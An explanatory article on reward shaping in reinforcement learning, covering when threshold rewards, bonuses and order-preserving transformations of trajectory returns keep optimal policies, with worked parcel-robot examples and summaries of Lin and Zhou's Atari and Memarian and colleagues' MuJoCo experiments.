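# Reward shaping based on whole trajectories and when it preserves optimal policies

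## Trajectories, returns and what it means to preserve an optimal policy

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent learns by trial and error. The agent acts, its surroundings change, and it receives a number called the reward. Most methods attach a reward to each step, but a designer can also attach one number to a whole trajectory, the full record of states and actions in an episode (one run of the task from start to finish). Reward shaping means changing or adding to the reward used in training while still judging success by the original reward. Designers often do this, usually to speed up learning. However, the agent may become very good at the changed task and worse at the original one.

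The standard model of such tasks is the Markov decision process. Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave (2022), in *Calculus on MDPs*, define it by six components: a set of states, a set of actions, the probability p(s′ | s, a) that action a in state s leads to state s′, a distribution μ over start states, a reward for each step, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. "Markov" means that what happens next depends only on the current state and action. The environment is deterministic if each state and action lead to a single possible next state, and stochastic otherwise. The agent's policy π gives the probability π(a | s) of choosing action a in state s.

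### A small task

Suppose a robot has to carry a parcel from a depot to a customer. At the depot it has two actions. "Corridor" takes it to a hallway for no reward, and one more step from there delivers the parcel for a reward of 10. "Yard" delivers the parcel in one step with probability 0.8, also for a reward of 10. With probability 0.2, "Yard" leaves the robot in mud for no reward. From the mud, the robot can push on and deliver a soaked parcel for a reward of 4, or give up for a reward of 0. Either choice ends the episode.

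The return G(τ) of a trajectory τ is the sum of its step rewards, with later rewards counting for less:

G(τ) = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

With γ = 0.9, the corridor trajectory has a return of 0.9 × 10 = 9, because its reward of 10 comes on the second step. A clean run across the yard has a return of 10, and a run through the mud that ends in delivery has a return of 0.9 × 4 = 3.6.

Discounting has two uses, according to the overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024). It keeps the return finite when an episode could go on forever, if γ is below 1 and the rewards are bounded. It also favours early rewards: at γ = 0.99, a final reward of 1 counts for 0.86 if the agent needs 15 steps to reach it and 0.84 if it needs 17. One can read γ as an assumption that the episode ends at each step with probability 1 − γ. When the episode's length is known in advance, one can set γ = 1.

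The best route depends on γ, though. At γ = 0.9, the corridor is worth 9 and the yard is worth 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 3.6 = 8.72 if the robot pushes on through the mud. At γ = 0.8, the corridor is worth 8 and the yard 8.64. A designer who lowers γ from 0.9 to 0.8 to make training easier therefore changes the best route from the corridor to the yard.

### The objective as a sum over trajectories

That figure of 8.72 is an average over the things that can happen after the robot enters the yard. The general objective has the same form. It runs over all possible trajectories and weights the return of each by its probability under the policy:

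J(π) = Σ P(τ | π) · G(τ)

An optimal policy is one that makes J as large as possible. *Multi-Level Discovery of Deep Options* (2017) writes out the probability of a trajectory as a product, starting with the probability of the start state and multiplying in two terms per step, one for the action and one for the state that follows. Grouping the terms by their origin gives

P(τ | π) = [μ(s₀) · p(s₁ | s₀, a₀) · p(s₂ | s₁, a₁) · …] × [π(a₀ | s₀) · π(a₁ | s₁) · …]

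The agent's policy affects only the right bracket. The environment alone determines the left bracket, which is why Lin and Zhou (2019) give it its own symbol in *Ranking Policy Gradient*.

The parcel task has four trajectories. Let q be the probability that the robot chooses the corridor, and u the probability that it pushes on if it lands in the mud.

| Trajectory | Environment's factor | Policy's factor | Return (γ = 0.9) |
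|---|---|---|---|
| Corridor, hallway, delivery | 1 | q | 9 |
| Yard, delivery | 0.8 | 1 − q | 10 |
| Yard, mud, push on | 0.2 | (1 − q)u | 3.6 |
| Yard, mud, give up | 0.2 | (1 − q)(1 − u) | 0 |

Multiplying across and adding up gives J = 9q + (1 − q)(8 + 0.72u). The largest value is 9, at q = 1.

The best trajectory in the table is the clean run across the yard, but the optimal policy never produces it. The robot can only choose whether to cross the yard, and crossing leads to the clean run with probability 0.8 and to the mud with probability 0.2.

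This difficulty goes away in a deterministic environment. From a given start state, the environment's factor is 1 for every trajectory that can occur, so a policy can put all its probability on any one of them. A language model writing a single answer acts in a deterministic environment. The start state is the prompt, each action appends a token (a word or a piece of one), and the next state is the resulting text. The only randomness is in the model's own sampling. If a user replies during the episode, the environment is no longer deterministic.

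In every operation on trajectory rewards, the designer replaces G(τ) in this formula with another number and leaves both brackets unchanged. This changes the values of the weighted sum, and the question is whether the same policies still maximize it.

### Why designers change the reward

In the parcel task the robot gets feedback within two steps. Practical tasks are often harder to learn from, as Bahrpeyma (2026) describes in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*. Rewards can be sparse. A robot arm may be rewarded only after it has reached for an object, grasped it and put it in the right place, so an untrained arm almost never receives a reward. Rewards can also be delayed, which makes it hard to connect a good outcome with the action that caused it. Or they can be coarse, with one score for a whole episode and no indication of which decisions earned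 it.

Shaping can supply the missing guidance. Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, draw on earlier work by Sorg to distinguish two roles of reward. It can define the task, and it can provide "bread crumbs" that help an agent learn the task efficiently. The learning algorithm receives a single number, so it cannot tell which part of the reward defines the task and which part is guidance. *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (2025) states the problem formally. Adding a term F to the reward R defines a new Markov decision process with the same states, actions and transition probabilities, and a policy that is optimal in the new process may be suboptimal in the original one.

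Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, asked which changes to the reward avoid this. Klassen (2016), in a lecture under the same title, illustrates the failure with a bicycle on a line of positions. Each step gives a reward of −1, reaching the goal at the right-hand end gives 100, and there is no discounting. To get the bicycle moving, the designer adds a bonus of 3 for every step to the right. Before the change, a step right followed by a step back gave a total of −2. Now the step right gives 2 and the step back gives −1, for a total of 1. By repeating the two steps without limit, the bicycle can collect more reward than it would by reaching the goal.

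Randløv and Alstrøm had seen the same problem in a more realistic bicycle simulation in 1998. Their agent earned a bonus whenever it got closer to the goal and lost nothing when it moved further off, so it kept circling the starting point in loops with a radius of 20 to 50 metres. Lecture slides from Brown University (2024) give the example of a soccer robot whose bonus for getting the ball can outweigh its reward for scoring.

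Bahrpeyma uses "shaping" only for rewards that a designer adds to the original, and treats replacing the reward or redistributing it over time as related methods. Lin and Zhou use the word more broadly, for an operation that replaces the return of a whole trajectory. The broad sense is more convenient for trajectory-level rewards, because all of these methods could change which policy is optimal.

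### What preservation can mean

The claim that "the optimal policy is preserved" is vague because a task can have many optimal policies. A precise statement has to be about sets of optimal policies.

Full preservation means that the set of optimal policies is the same before and after shaping. *Hidden Symmetries and Model Reduction in Markov Decision Processes* (2022) defines policy-invariant shaping this way, with the transition probabilities unchanged.

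One-way preservation is weaker. It requires every policy that is optimal after shaping to have been optimal before, but some of the original optimal policies may become suboptimal. Suppose the robot's hallway ends in two doors, both of which lead to the customer for a reward of 10. A bonus of 0.5 for the left door makes all right-door policies suboptimal, but any policy that is optimal under the new reward still delivers as well as possible. One-way preservation is therefore enough for a designer who needs one good policy, but not for one who wants a variety of equally good behaviour.

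The direction of the inclusion matters. If the designer assigns the same reward to every trajectory, every policy is optimal, including those that were optimal before, and the reward is useless for choosing between them.

Abel and colleagues call a policy ε-optimal if its expected return from the start state is at most ε below the best possible. Suppose the designer adds a bonus of 0.5 for choosing the yard. The yard is now worth 9.22 in training and the corridor 9, so the optimum has changed and preservation fails in both senses. Under the original reward, the yard is worth 8.72, so choosing it is 0.28-optimal. That loss would be tolerable for many purposes. When exact preservation can't be achieved, it can still be useful to guarantee that any policy that is optimal after shaping is ε-optimal under the original reward.

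A guarantee that the optimal policy is preserved does not cover an agent that stops short of the optimum, as trained agents commonly do, because two reward functions can have the same best policy and rank all the others differently. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, point out that practical algorithms are not guaranteed to find a global optimum, so it may be prudent to preserve the ranking of all policies and not just which ones are optimal.

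### For which environments, and from which states

A claim that a bonus preserves the optimal policy must also say which environments it covers. With a smaller bonus of 0.2, the yard is worth 8.92 in training, which is still less than the corridor's 9. The corridor remains the only optimal route, so the bonus is harmless in this task. Now suppose the probability of mud is 0.18 instead of 0.2. The yard is worth 8.85 under the original reward, so the corridor is still best. But the bonus raises the yard's value to 9.05 and makes it the better route in training, so a small change in the environment is enough to make the same bonus harmful.

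A guarantee for a single task can therefore rely on that task's transition probabilities, while a guarantee for every environment must hold for any transition probabilities. *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) similarly distinguishes two rewards that share an optimal policy under given transition probabilities from two that share it under all of them. Jenner and colleagues use a strong requirement of the second kind, calling an added reward optimality-preserving only if it leaves the set of optimal policies unchanged for any original reward, in any environment compatible with a given list of possible transitions. The list allows for partial knowledge. For example, a designer may know that a robot can't pass through a wall but not how often its wheels slip.

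The broad guarantee is useful to a designer who doesn't know the probabilities, or who trains in a simulator and deploys somewhere else. It is harder to get, and it rules out reward changes that would preserve the optimal policy in the task at hand. A guarantee can also have a scope in between, such as all deterministic environments, or all tasks in which every episode has the same length.

The scope also depends on where the agent starts. In the formula for J above, u drops out when q = 1, because a robot that always takes the corridor never reaches the mud. Its policy is therefore optimal from the depot even if it would wrongly give up in the mud. A policy that is optimal in every state has to push on there as well. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) gives a two-state example in which two policies both stay in the left-hand state forever and differ only in what they would do in the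 right-hand state. No reward function can give one of them a higher value than the other from the starting state.

Shaping can preserve the set of policies that are optimal from the start but change the best action in another state. If we add a bonus of 5 for giving up in the mud, then choosing the yard from the depot and giving up in the mud is worth 8 + 0.2 × 0.9 × 5 = 8.9. This is still below 9, so the same policies are optimal from the start. In the mud itself, however, giving up is now worth 5 and pushing on is worth 4, so giving up becomes the best action. A robot that strays into the yard during training, or that somebody puts down in the mud, will learn to give up when it should push on.

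A large enough change of this kind does affect the robot's behaviour from the depot. With a bonus of 6, the yard is worth 9.08 and the robot heads for the mud on purpose. Skalse and colleagues find more generally that the reward in states an optimal policy could reach but doesn't visit can vary a great deal without affecting that policy's behaviour, as long as it never makes going there worthwhile.

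The objective J measures optimality from the start. If there are several possible start states, J averages over them. The agent can see which one it is in, so a policy that is free to act differently in each state maximises J only if it does as well as possible from every start state that can occur. In language-model training, this means doing as well as possible on each prompt.

### Four ways to change a trajectory's reward

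The main operations differ in what they put in the place of G(τ):

- Transforming the return means training on some function of G(τ), such as a threshold reward that is 1 when the return reaches a cutoff and 0 otherwise.
- Adding a bonus means training on G(τ) plus another number, which can arrive at the end of the episode or in instalments along the way, as in potential-based shaping, where each step pays the discounted change in a number assigned to the states.
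- Spreading a score over steps means dividing a single number for the whole episode into step rewards, so that the learner gets its feedback earlier.
- Scoring trajectories relative to one another means sampling several from the same start state, for instance several answers to one prompt, and rewarding each by how it compares with the rest, so that the reward for a given answer also depends on the policy that wrote the others.

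## Rewarding only the best trajectories

A threshold reward reduces an episode's return to whether it reached a cutoff. Lin and Zhou used this reward in a learning method they call trajectory reward shaping, which aims to let an agent learn from fewer episodes. Many algorithms estimate how much reward each action will eventually bring, and these estimates can take a long time to settle. Their agent instead collects its best episodes and learns to copy them.

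### The threshold reward

The theory covers tasks with finitely many states and actions, a maximum episode length T and no discounting, so the return G(τ) is the plain sum of the rewards. Let R_max be the highest return of any possible trajectory. The designer chooses a small tolerance ε ≥ 0, sets the cutoff to c = R_max − ε, and replaces the return with

w(τ) = 1 if G(τ) ≥ c, and w(τ) = 0 otherwise.

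Call a trajectory "good" if it reaches the cutoff. All other trajectories now contribute 0 to the objective, which leaves

J_w(π) = Σ P(τ | π) · w(τ) = the probability that policy π produces a good trajectory.

Lin and Zhou use the game Pommerman as an introductory example. The agent moves around a board and lays bombs. It gets −2 for each step and 100 for killing its opponent. With a cutoff of 80, a kill within ten steps gets a reward of 1, and a slower kill gets 0, the same as a loss. A kill on the fourth step has a return of 92, but it gets the same threshold reward as a kill on the tenth.

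Rewarding only the best trajectories keeps optimal policies optimal if the environment is deterministic and the best return from every start state is at least c. A policy that is optimal under the original reward achieves the best return from every start state, so it reaches the cutoff with probability 1. The highest possible value of J_w is therefore 1. Any policy with that value produces only good trajectories, so its expected return is at least R_max − ε and it is ε-optimal.

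If ε = 0, every such policy has an expected return of exactly R_max, and the optimal policies are fully preserved. If ε > 0, all the original optimal policies remain optimal, but worse policies can become optimal too, which rules out even one-way preservation. These policies are never more than ε worse than the original optimal ones.

Lin and Zhou prove the case ε = 0 by contradiction. If an optimal policy sometimes produced a trajectory below the cutoff, shifting that trajectory's probability onto a good one would give a better policy. The shifted probabilities form a valid distribution, but in a stochastic environment there may be no policy that produces it. A policy also can't shift probability from one start state to another, since the environment chooses where the episode begins.

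### Start states that cannot reach the cutoff

For this reason, Lin and Zhou also require each start state to lead to at least one good trajectory. Any task with a single start state meets this condition if the cutoff is attainable. They list dialogue systems, Go and video games as other tasks that meet it.

Their example of a task that doesn't is a small deterministic tree with two start states, A and B. The agent makes two binary choices from each, so there are four trajectories per start state.

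| Start state | Returns of its four trajectories | Good trajectories at c = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10, 2, 2, 2 | 1 |
| B | 3, 2, 2, 2 | 0 |

Suppose the two start states are equally likely. The best policy takes the trajectory worth 10 from A and the one worth 3 from B, for an expected return of 6.5. With a cutoff of R_max = 10, the new objective is

J_w(π) = ½ × P(the trajectory worth 10 | start in A) + ½ × 0.

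The highest expected threshold reward is 0.5, and the agent's behaviour in B has no effect on it, so the agent gets no training signal from B. A policy that always takes a trajectory worth 2 from B is as good as any other under the threshold reward, but its expected return is only 6.

Lin and Zhou suggest two repairs. One uses potential-based shaping to raise the best return available from start state B to 10. They give a potential of 7 to the final state of the trajectory worth 3, and 0 to every other state. Without discounting, the added rewards along a trajectory sum to the potential of its last state minus that of its first. The shaping therefore adds 7 to the trajectory worth 3 and nothing to the other seven, so both start states now lead to a trajectory with a return of 10.

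The repair works in the tree because the 7 is on the right final state. Suppose the designer instead puts a potential of 8 at the end of one of B's trajectories worth 2. That trajectory now reaches 10, the one worth 3 stays below the cutoff, and the agent learns the wrong route. As *Truncated Horizon Policy Search* (2018) restates the invariance theorem of Ng, Harada and Russell, with costs in place of rewards, no potential function changes the optimal policy in any state. When episodes end, however, the theorem requires a potential of 0 on the final states, so it doesn't cover this kind of shaping.

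A potential of −7 on start state B would meet that requirement. The added rewards then sum to 0 − (−7) = 7 for each of the four trajectories from B, so their returns become 10, 9, 9 and 9 and their ranking stays the same. The designer still has to know that the gap is 7, and Lin and Zhou concede that designers may not know this in practice.

Their other repair, which they call more realistic, gives each start state its own cutoff. All cutoffs begin at the lowest of the start states' best returns, which is 3 in the tree. The agent then tracks the best return it has found from each start state and raises that state's cutoff to match. In the tree, a cutoff of 3 already excludes everything except the best trajectory from each start state. Once the agent finds the trajectory worth 10, A's cutoff rises to 10 and B's stays at 3.

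If exploration eventually finds the best trajectory from every start state, the reward becomes 1 for trajectories that are the best from their start state and 0 for the rest. In a deterministic environment, that gives full preservation. But the agent has to begin in each start state often enough to find a good trajectory there, which is hard if there are thousands of them. It also has to delete the episodes it stored under earlier, lower cutoffs, or it will keep copying them. Setting the initial value to 3 requires some knowledge of the best returns, so a designer without it would have to start lower. Lin and Zhou leave the practical implementation and the theory for general tasks to later work.

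### States from which the cutoff is out of reach

Even with a single start state, the threshold reward can remove the training signal partway through an episode. For example, if the parcel task has no discounting and the yard always leads to the mud, then with c = 10 the corridor has a threshold reward of 1 and both routes through the mud have a threshold reward of 0. The optimal policies from the depot are still all those that take the corridor.

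Under the original reward, pushing on in the mud was better than giving up by 4. Under the threshold reward, both actions score 0, so a policy that gives up there is as good as one that pushes on. In any state where the cutoff is no longer attainable, every action likewise scores 0 and is therefore optimal. The threshold reward can thus preserve optimality from the start state while losing it in other states.

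This matters in practice because trained agents stray from the best path. Many use a softmax, a function that turns the scores of the available actions into probabilities. Lin and Zhou point out that a softmax gives every action a probability above 0, so the policy can get arbitrarily close to the optimum but never reach it. A robot with a softmax policy will sometimes enter the yard, and it won't have learned in training what to do in the mud.

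The threshold reward also stops distinguishing between actions once the agent has secured the cutoff. Suppose the robot gets 10 for the delivery and 1 more for closing the gate afterwards, and the designer sets ε = 1. After the delivery, the robot has reached the cutoff of 10, so the threshold reward will be 1 whether or not it closes the gate. Leaving the gate open loses 1, which is within the tolerance that the designer chose. The loss in the mud exceeds the tolerance because the robot forgoes all 4 of the reward it could still have earned.

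### From a probability to a set of examples to copy

The threshold reward alone does not make learning easier. If good trajectories are rare, an agent that learns directly from w(τ) receives zero reward almost every time. Learning becomes more efficient in the next step, when Lin and Zhou replace J_w with a lower bound that the agent can maximise by imitation.

Suppose there are K good trajectories. The logarithm of an average is at least as large as the average of the logarithms, so

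log [ (1/K) Σ P(τ | π) ] ≥ (1/K) Σ log P(τ | π),

where both sums run over the good trajectories. Maximising the left side is the same as maximising J_w. On the right side, the logarithm turns the product of the environment's factor and the policy's factor into a sum, so the environment's part drops out of the comparison between policies. What remains to maximise is

Σ log π(a | s), summed over every step of every good trajectory.

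This is supervised learning, which fits a model to examples with known answers. The states are the inputs, and the actions taken in the good trajectories are the answers. The examples can come from any policy, so the agent can learn from old episodes or from those of another agent.

The size of a return above the cutoff also has no effect on imitation. If w(τ) were the return for good trajectories instead of 1, it would add only the constant log w(τ) to each term. Imitation therefore doesn't favor a return of 10 over a return of 9 when both reach the cutoff. Lin and Zhou present this as a sign of generality, since their result holds for any positive reward on the good trajectories.

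The bound and the objective can disagree about which policies are best. Suppose there are two good trajectories, and compare three policies that never produce anything else:

| Probabilities of the two good trajectories | J_w | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 1 | −0.69 |
| 0.9 and 0.1 | 1 | −1.20 |
| 1 and 0 | 1 | −∞ |

All three are optimal under the threshold reward, but only the even split maximises the bound. Lin and Zhou therefore assume that some policy, which they call uniformly near-optimal, produces every good trajectory with the same probability 1/K. If such a policy exists, it maximises the bound. With c = R_max, imitation then leads to a policy that is optimal under the original reward, but other optimal policies may be lost.

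They prove that such a policy exists when three conditions hold together:

- the environment is deterministic;
- each start state leads to exactly one optimal trajectory;
- all start states are equally likely.

If there are K start states, a policy that follows the best trajectory from each start state produces each of those trajectories with probability 1/K. These conditions are sufficient but not necessary. For example, if a single start state leads to two equally good final states, the agent can choose between them with equal probability.

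With a loose cutoff, the assumption can fail even in a simple deterministic task. Suppose a robot travels to a hall and then on to a customer, and earns a reward of 2 for each leg it travels fast and 1 for each leg it travels slowly. The four possible trajectories have returns of 4, 3, 3 and 2, so with c = 3 all of them are good except slow–slow. The robot goes fast on each leg in two of the three good trajectories. Its policy depends only on the current state, so its choice in the hall cannot depend on how fast it went on the first leg. The policy that best imitates the good trajectories therefore goes slowly with probability 1/3 on each leg, and it produces slow–slow, which misses the cutoff, with probability 1/9. An agent that always goes fast never misses the cutoff.

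With c = 4, only fast–fast is left and the problem disappears. More generally, suppose the environment is deterministic, c = R_max and the state includes the number of steps so far. If two optimal trajectories pass through the same state, both continue optimally from there, so the beginning of one followed by the end of the other is also optimal. Imitation can therefore mix these trajectories without lowering the return. A lower cutoff makes examples easier to find, but mixing them may then lower the return.

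### The two-stage algorithm

Nobody knows the full set of good trajectories in advance, so the algorithm has to find them. Lin and Zhou divide the work between an exploration agent, which plays the game, and a learning agent, which imitates the best episodes. Training repeats these steps:

1. The exploration agent acts, either at random or with any existing reinforcement learning algorithm. It stores each step in an ordinary replay buffer, a memory of past experience.
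2. Every few steps, the learning agent draws a batch of examples from a separate buffer that holds only good episodes, and adjusts its policy to imitate them. The exploration agent usually learns from the ordinary buffer.
3. When an episode ends, the program adds up its rewards. If the total is at least c, it copies the whole episode into the buffer of good episodes.
4. From time to time, the program tests the learning agent, which now always takes its top-ranked action. Training stops when the agent reaches the best performance.

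The learning agent gives each action a score λ. Only the order of the scores matters, so they don't have to predict returns. For an example in which the good episode took action i, the agent minimises

Σ max(0, 1 + λ_j − λ_i), summed over all other actions j.

This loss is 0 when the copied action's score is at least 1 higher than every alternative's. If the copied action has a score of 2 and the alternatives have scores of 1.5 and 0, the loss is 0.5 + 0 = 0.5, and training pushes the scores of 2 and 1.5 further apart.

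Imitation also makes the updates less noisy. A standard policy gradient method estimates from sampled episodes how to change the policy. Lin and Zhou show that the variance of this estimate is at most proportional to T²M², where T is the episode length and M is the largest absolute return. For imitation, the bound contains neither T nor M. With episodes of 100 steps and returns of up to 10, the bound falls by a factor of a million, although the variance may fall by less.

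Long episodes remain difficult because the agent still has to find good trajectories by exploring. Lin and Zhou calculate the probability of this for an agent that acts at random in a binary tree. If K of the N trajectories are good, the agent finds at least one of them in k episodes with probability 1 − (1 − K/N)^k. With one good trajectory, the probability of finding it within 1,000 episodes is about 62% for ten steps (N = 1,024) and about 0.1% for twenty.

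They also bound the return of an agent that imitates imperfectly. Under the three conditions for a uniform policy, and with returns scaled so that R_max = 1, the expected return is with high probability at least (1 + e)^(−η(m−1)T). Here e ≈ 2.718, m is the number of actions, T is the number of steps per episode, and η is an upper limit on the share of examples that the agent gets wrong. The bound does not depend on the number of states, which is encouraging for large tasks. With two actions and η = 1%, it is 0.88 for episodes of 10 steps and 0.27 for episodes of 100 steps. With six actions and 1,000 steps, it is practically 0, so the evidence for long video games has to come from experiments.

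### Experiments on Atari games

Lin and Zhou tested the method on Atari 2600 games, with the option that randomly repeats the agent's previous action turned off. They compared their agent with four algorithms that estimate the value of actions (DQN, C51, IQN and Rainbow) and with self-imitation learning, an earlier imitation method. They ran each algorithm with five random seeds and plotted average return against steps played, with 95% confidence intervals. The learning agent used the same type of network as DQN and updated it every four steps on a batch of 32 examples.

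The new method needed fewer steps of play than its competitors on all the games tested. It also reached the highest final performance on four of them: Robotank, Double Dunk, Pitfall and Pong. The comparison with plain IQN is especially informative because the new method also used IQN to choose actions during play on every game except Pong, but added imitation of the best episodes.

Lin and Zhou examined which parts of the method produced the gain on Pong. They combined imitation of good episodes with three kinds of policy, including a simple softmax policy without the ranking loss. Imitation far outperformed PPO, a widely used algorithm that learns only from its current policy's episodes, and needed fewer steps than ACER, which can reuse old ones. The ranking loss sped up learning further. Filtering and imitating episodes therefore produced much of the gain, at least on Pong, where good episodes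 are easy to find.

In tests of several cutoffs on Double Dunk, Breakout and Bank Heist, agents trained with higher cutoffs needed more steps to converge but ended with better performance. This fits the theory, because a small ε allows few mediocre episodes but also leaves fewer episodes to copy.

Lin and Zhou tuned only the cutoff, c, across the experiments. A well-chosen cutoff contains information about what counts as a good score in a particular game. The competing algorithms lacked this information, which may explain some of the advantage over them. Lin and Zhou treat c as a parameter to tune except in dialogue and recommender systems, where they argue that designers already know a suitable value because they write the reward function themselves. If the designer sets c above R_max by mistake, the buffer of good episodes stays empty and the agent learns nothing.

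In the proof, each good trajectory counts once, but the implementation keeps duplicates, so a trajectory that the exploration agent finds often gets more weight. Lin and Zhou found this simplification reasonable in practice. They say the main theoretical uncertainty for general tasks is whether the uniform policy exists, but they judge that this had a negligible effect on performance.

### Other ways to copy good episodes

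The idea of learning from one's own successes is older than this method. In *Self-Imitation Learning* (2018), the agent copies a past action only if the return that followed was higher than its current estimate of the state's value. *Self-Imitation Learning from Demonstrations* (2022) writes out the loss. Apart from a term that encourages varied behaviour, each stored step contributes

−log π(a | s) · max(R − V(s), 0),

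where R is the return from that step onwards and V(s) is the estimated value of the state. Each state thus has its own cutoff, which changes as the agent learns, and a larger surprise gets more weight.

This avoids some of the gaps left by a single cutoff. In the tree, if the agent's estimate for start state B is 2.2, the trajectory worth 3 exceeds it by 0.8 and the agent copies it. In the mud, an agent with an estimate of 1 would copy an episode in which it kept going and earned 4. But while the estimates are low, the agent also copies actions that are merely better than it expected. Lin and Zhou describe a trade-off in which a stricter filter yields fewer examples that are closer to optimal behaviour. They add that the theory behind self-imitation learning uses a modified objective, which rewards randomness in the policy along with the return, so its optimum can differ from that of the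 original task.

Dai, Liu and Bharath (2020) returned to whole episodes in *Episodic Self-Imitation Learning with Hindsight*, which presents a method for robot control tasks with sparse rewards. Learning with hindsight means treating a failed episode as a success at whatever it did achieve, such as moving an object to where it ended up. A selection module filters out episodes that would teach undesirable behaviour. In several simulated tasks, the method beat algorithms that learn only from their current policy's episodes and performed about as well as the best algorithms that reuse old episodes.

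All of these methods use a filter to select what the agent copies. If good behaviour in some state never passes the filter, the agent can't learn it by imitation, and if an episode passes because of luck, the agent copies any bad decisions in it. The same applies to rejection sampling for language models, in which developers train a model on whichever of its own answers pass a check.

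## Transformations that keep the ranking of trajectories

An order-preserving transformation changes the returns but, unlike a threshold reward, keeps the ranking of all trajectories. Squaring the returns is one example, if none are negative. Memarian, Goo and colleagues (2021) proved in *Self-Supervised Online Reward Shaping in Sparse-Reward Environments* that an agent in a deterministic environment needs only this ranking to find an optimal policy.

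### The ranking theorem

The theorem compares two step rewards, r and r′, in the same environment with the same discount factor. Write G_r(τ) for the return of trajectory τ under r. The two rewards are order-equivalent if, for every pair of trajectories,

G_r(τ₁) ≤ G_r(τ₂) exactly when G_r′(τ₁) ≤ G_r′(τ₂).

Trajectories that tie under one reward must therefore also tie under the other. The theorem states that in a deterministic environment, order-equivalent rewards have the same set of optimal policies. The proof has four steps:

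1. Let Q(s, a) be the best expected return that the agent can get under r by taking action a in state s. Because the environment is deterministic, the agent can follow any available trajectory with certainty. Q(s, a) is therefore the highest return of any single trajectory that starts in s with action a.
2. Action a is optimal in s if Q(s, a) is at least as high as Q(s, b) for every other action b. By step 1, this means that the best trajectory starting with a ranks at least as high as the best one starting with b.
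3. This condition depends only on the ranking. Since r′ ranks the trajectories in the same way, a is optimal under r′ exactly when it is optimal under r.
4. A policy is optimal in every state if it takes only optimal actions. The two rewards share those actions, so they share the optimal policies.

Only step 1 uses determinism. In a stochastic environment, the value of an action is an average of the returns of several trajectories, and this average depends on the sizes of the returns as well as their ranking.

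The proof only uses comparisons between trajectories that start in the same state. Two rewards therefore give a language model the same optimal policies if they rank the answers to each prompt in the same order. The full ranking doesn't have to match, because swapping the two worst answers to a prompt doesn't change which one is best.

### Why no start state has to reach a cutoff

The same reasoning applies when the designer replaces the return with a trajectory-level reward f(G(τ)), where f is strictly increasing. Let M be the highest return available from a given start state. The highest transformed reward from that state is f(M), and only trajectories with a return of M achieve it. This is true for any value of M, so the designer doesn't need the start-state condition that Lin and Zhou imposed on the threshold reward.

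Their tree with two start states shows the difference:

| Start state | Returns | Squared returns | Threshold reward at c = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10, 2, 2, 2 | 100, 4, 4, 4 | 1, 0, 0, 0 |
| B | 3, 2, 2, 2 | 9, 4, 4, 4 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |

The threshold function never decreases, but it is flat below the cutoff, so it maps B's returns of 3 and 2 to the same value. In a deterministic environment, a function that never decreases keeps every originally optimal policy optimal. It makes no other policies optimal if it maps the best return from each start state to a higher value than any other return available from that state. A strictly increasing function always meets this condition.

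It also keeps the training signal after a mistake. In the parcel task without discounting, squaring raises the return for pushing on from 4 to 16 and leaves the return for giving up at 0, so a robot in the mud still gets a higher return by pushing on.

A strictly increasing function can still make learning slow. For example, 1/(1 + e^(10 − G)), a smooth version of the threshold at 10, maps returns of 3 and 2 to about 0.0009 and 0.0003. The better trajectory from B is still optimal, but a learning algorithm could easily miss such a small difference.

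### Learning a dense reward from the ranking

Many rewards produce the same optimal policies, but some are easier to learn from than others. Memarian and colleagues use this fact in self-supervised online reward shaping (SORS), an algorithm that replaces a sparse reward with a dense one, which gives feedback at most steps. SORS ranks the agent's own episodes by their sparse reward, so nobody has to label them.

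Training alternates between learning a reward and learning a policy:

1. The agent acts at random for a while, and the program stores its trajectories in a buffer.
2. The program draws pairs of trajectories from the buffer and labels each pair according to which one has the higher sparse return.
3. A neural network assigns a reward to each step. The program adds up these rewards along each trajectory and adjusts the network so that the trajectory with the higher sparse return also gets the higher learned return.
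4. An ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm trains the policy on the learned reward. The new policy produces more trajectories for the buffer, and steps 2 to 4 repeat.

Step 3 treats the ranking as a classification problem. If R(τ) is the learned return, the predicted probability that τ₁ is better than τ₂ is

P(τ₁ better than τ₂) = e^R(τ₁) / (e^R(τ₁) + e^R(τ₂)).

The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the correct label. If two trajectories have learned returns of 2 and 1, the predicted probability that the first is better is 0.73. The loss is 0.31 if the label says the first is better and 1.31 if it says the second is.

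The formal definition of order-equivalence is too strict for making sparse rewards denser, because it covers every finite sequence of steps, including unfinished episodes. Suppose that steps x and y both have a sparse reward of 0. Then x alone has the same return as x followed by y, so an order-equivalent reward must satisfy r′(x) = r′(x) + γr′(y). Therefore r′(y) must also be 0, and the new reward can't be denser than the old one. Skalse and colleagues prove a similar result for sequences that can occur in the environment.

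The proof only compares ways of completing an episode from the same state, so a weaker condition is enough. Without discounting, a delivery could give rewards of 5 and then 5 instead of 0 and then 10. The total stays the same, although the return of the unfinished episode rises from 0 to 5. SORS can therefore aim for a dense reward that ranks complete episodes correctly.

Memarian and colleagues also considered using the learned reward as a potential in potential-based shaping, which would have guaranteed that the optimal policies stayed the same. They decided against it because such shaping is equivalent to changing the agent's initial value estimates, and its effect can be "learned away" over time. Replacing the reward has a more lasting effect, but the guarantee then depends on how well the network has learned the ranking.

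### Experiments with simulated robots

Memarian and colleagues tested SORS on six movement tasks in MuJoCo, a physics simulator: Hopper, Walker2d, HalfCheetah, Swimmer, Ant and Humanoid. The tasks range in size from Swimmer, with 8 observed numbers and 2 controls, to Humanoid, with 376 observed numbers and 17 controls. To make the rewards sparse, the researchers withheld them and delivered the accumulated sum every 20 steps, or at the end of the episode if that came first.

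The experiments compared three agents, all using soft actor-critic (SAC), a standard algorithm for continuous control. One learned from the delayed reward, one from the simulator's original dense reward, and one from the reward that SORS inferred from the delayed reward. Each agent trained for a million steps with five random seeds. The SORS agent updated its reward every 1,000 steps, using 100 batches of 10 trajectory pairs, and averaged the outputs of four reward networks to reduce variation between runs.

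The learning curves show that SORS learned faster than the delayed-reward agent on all six tasks. It also roughly matched the speed and final performance of the agent trained on the original dense reward on every task except HalfCheetah. On Swimmer, SORS found a better policy than the dense-reward agent. No policy can beat the optimum for the original reward, so the dense-reward agent must not have reached that optimum.

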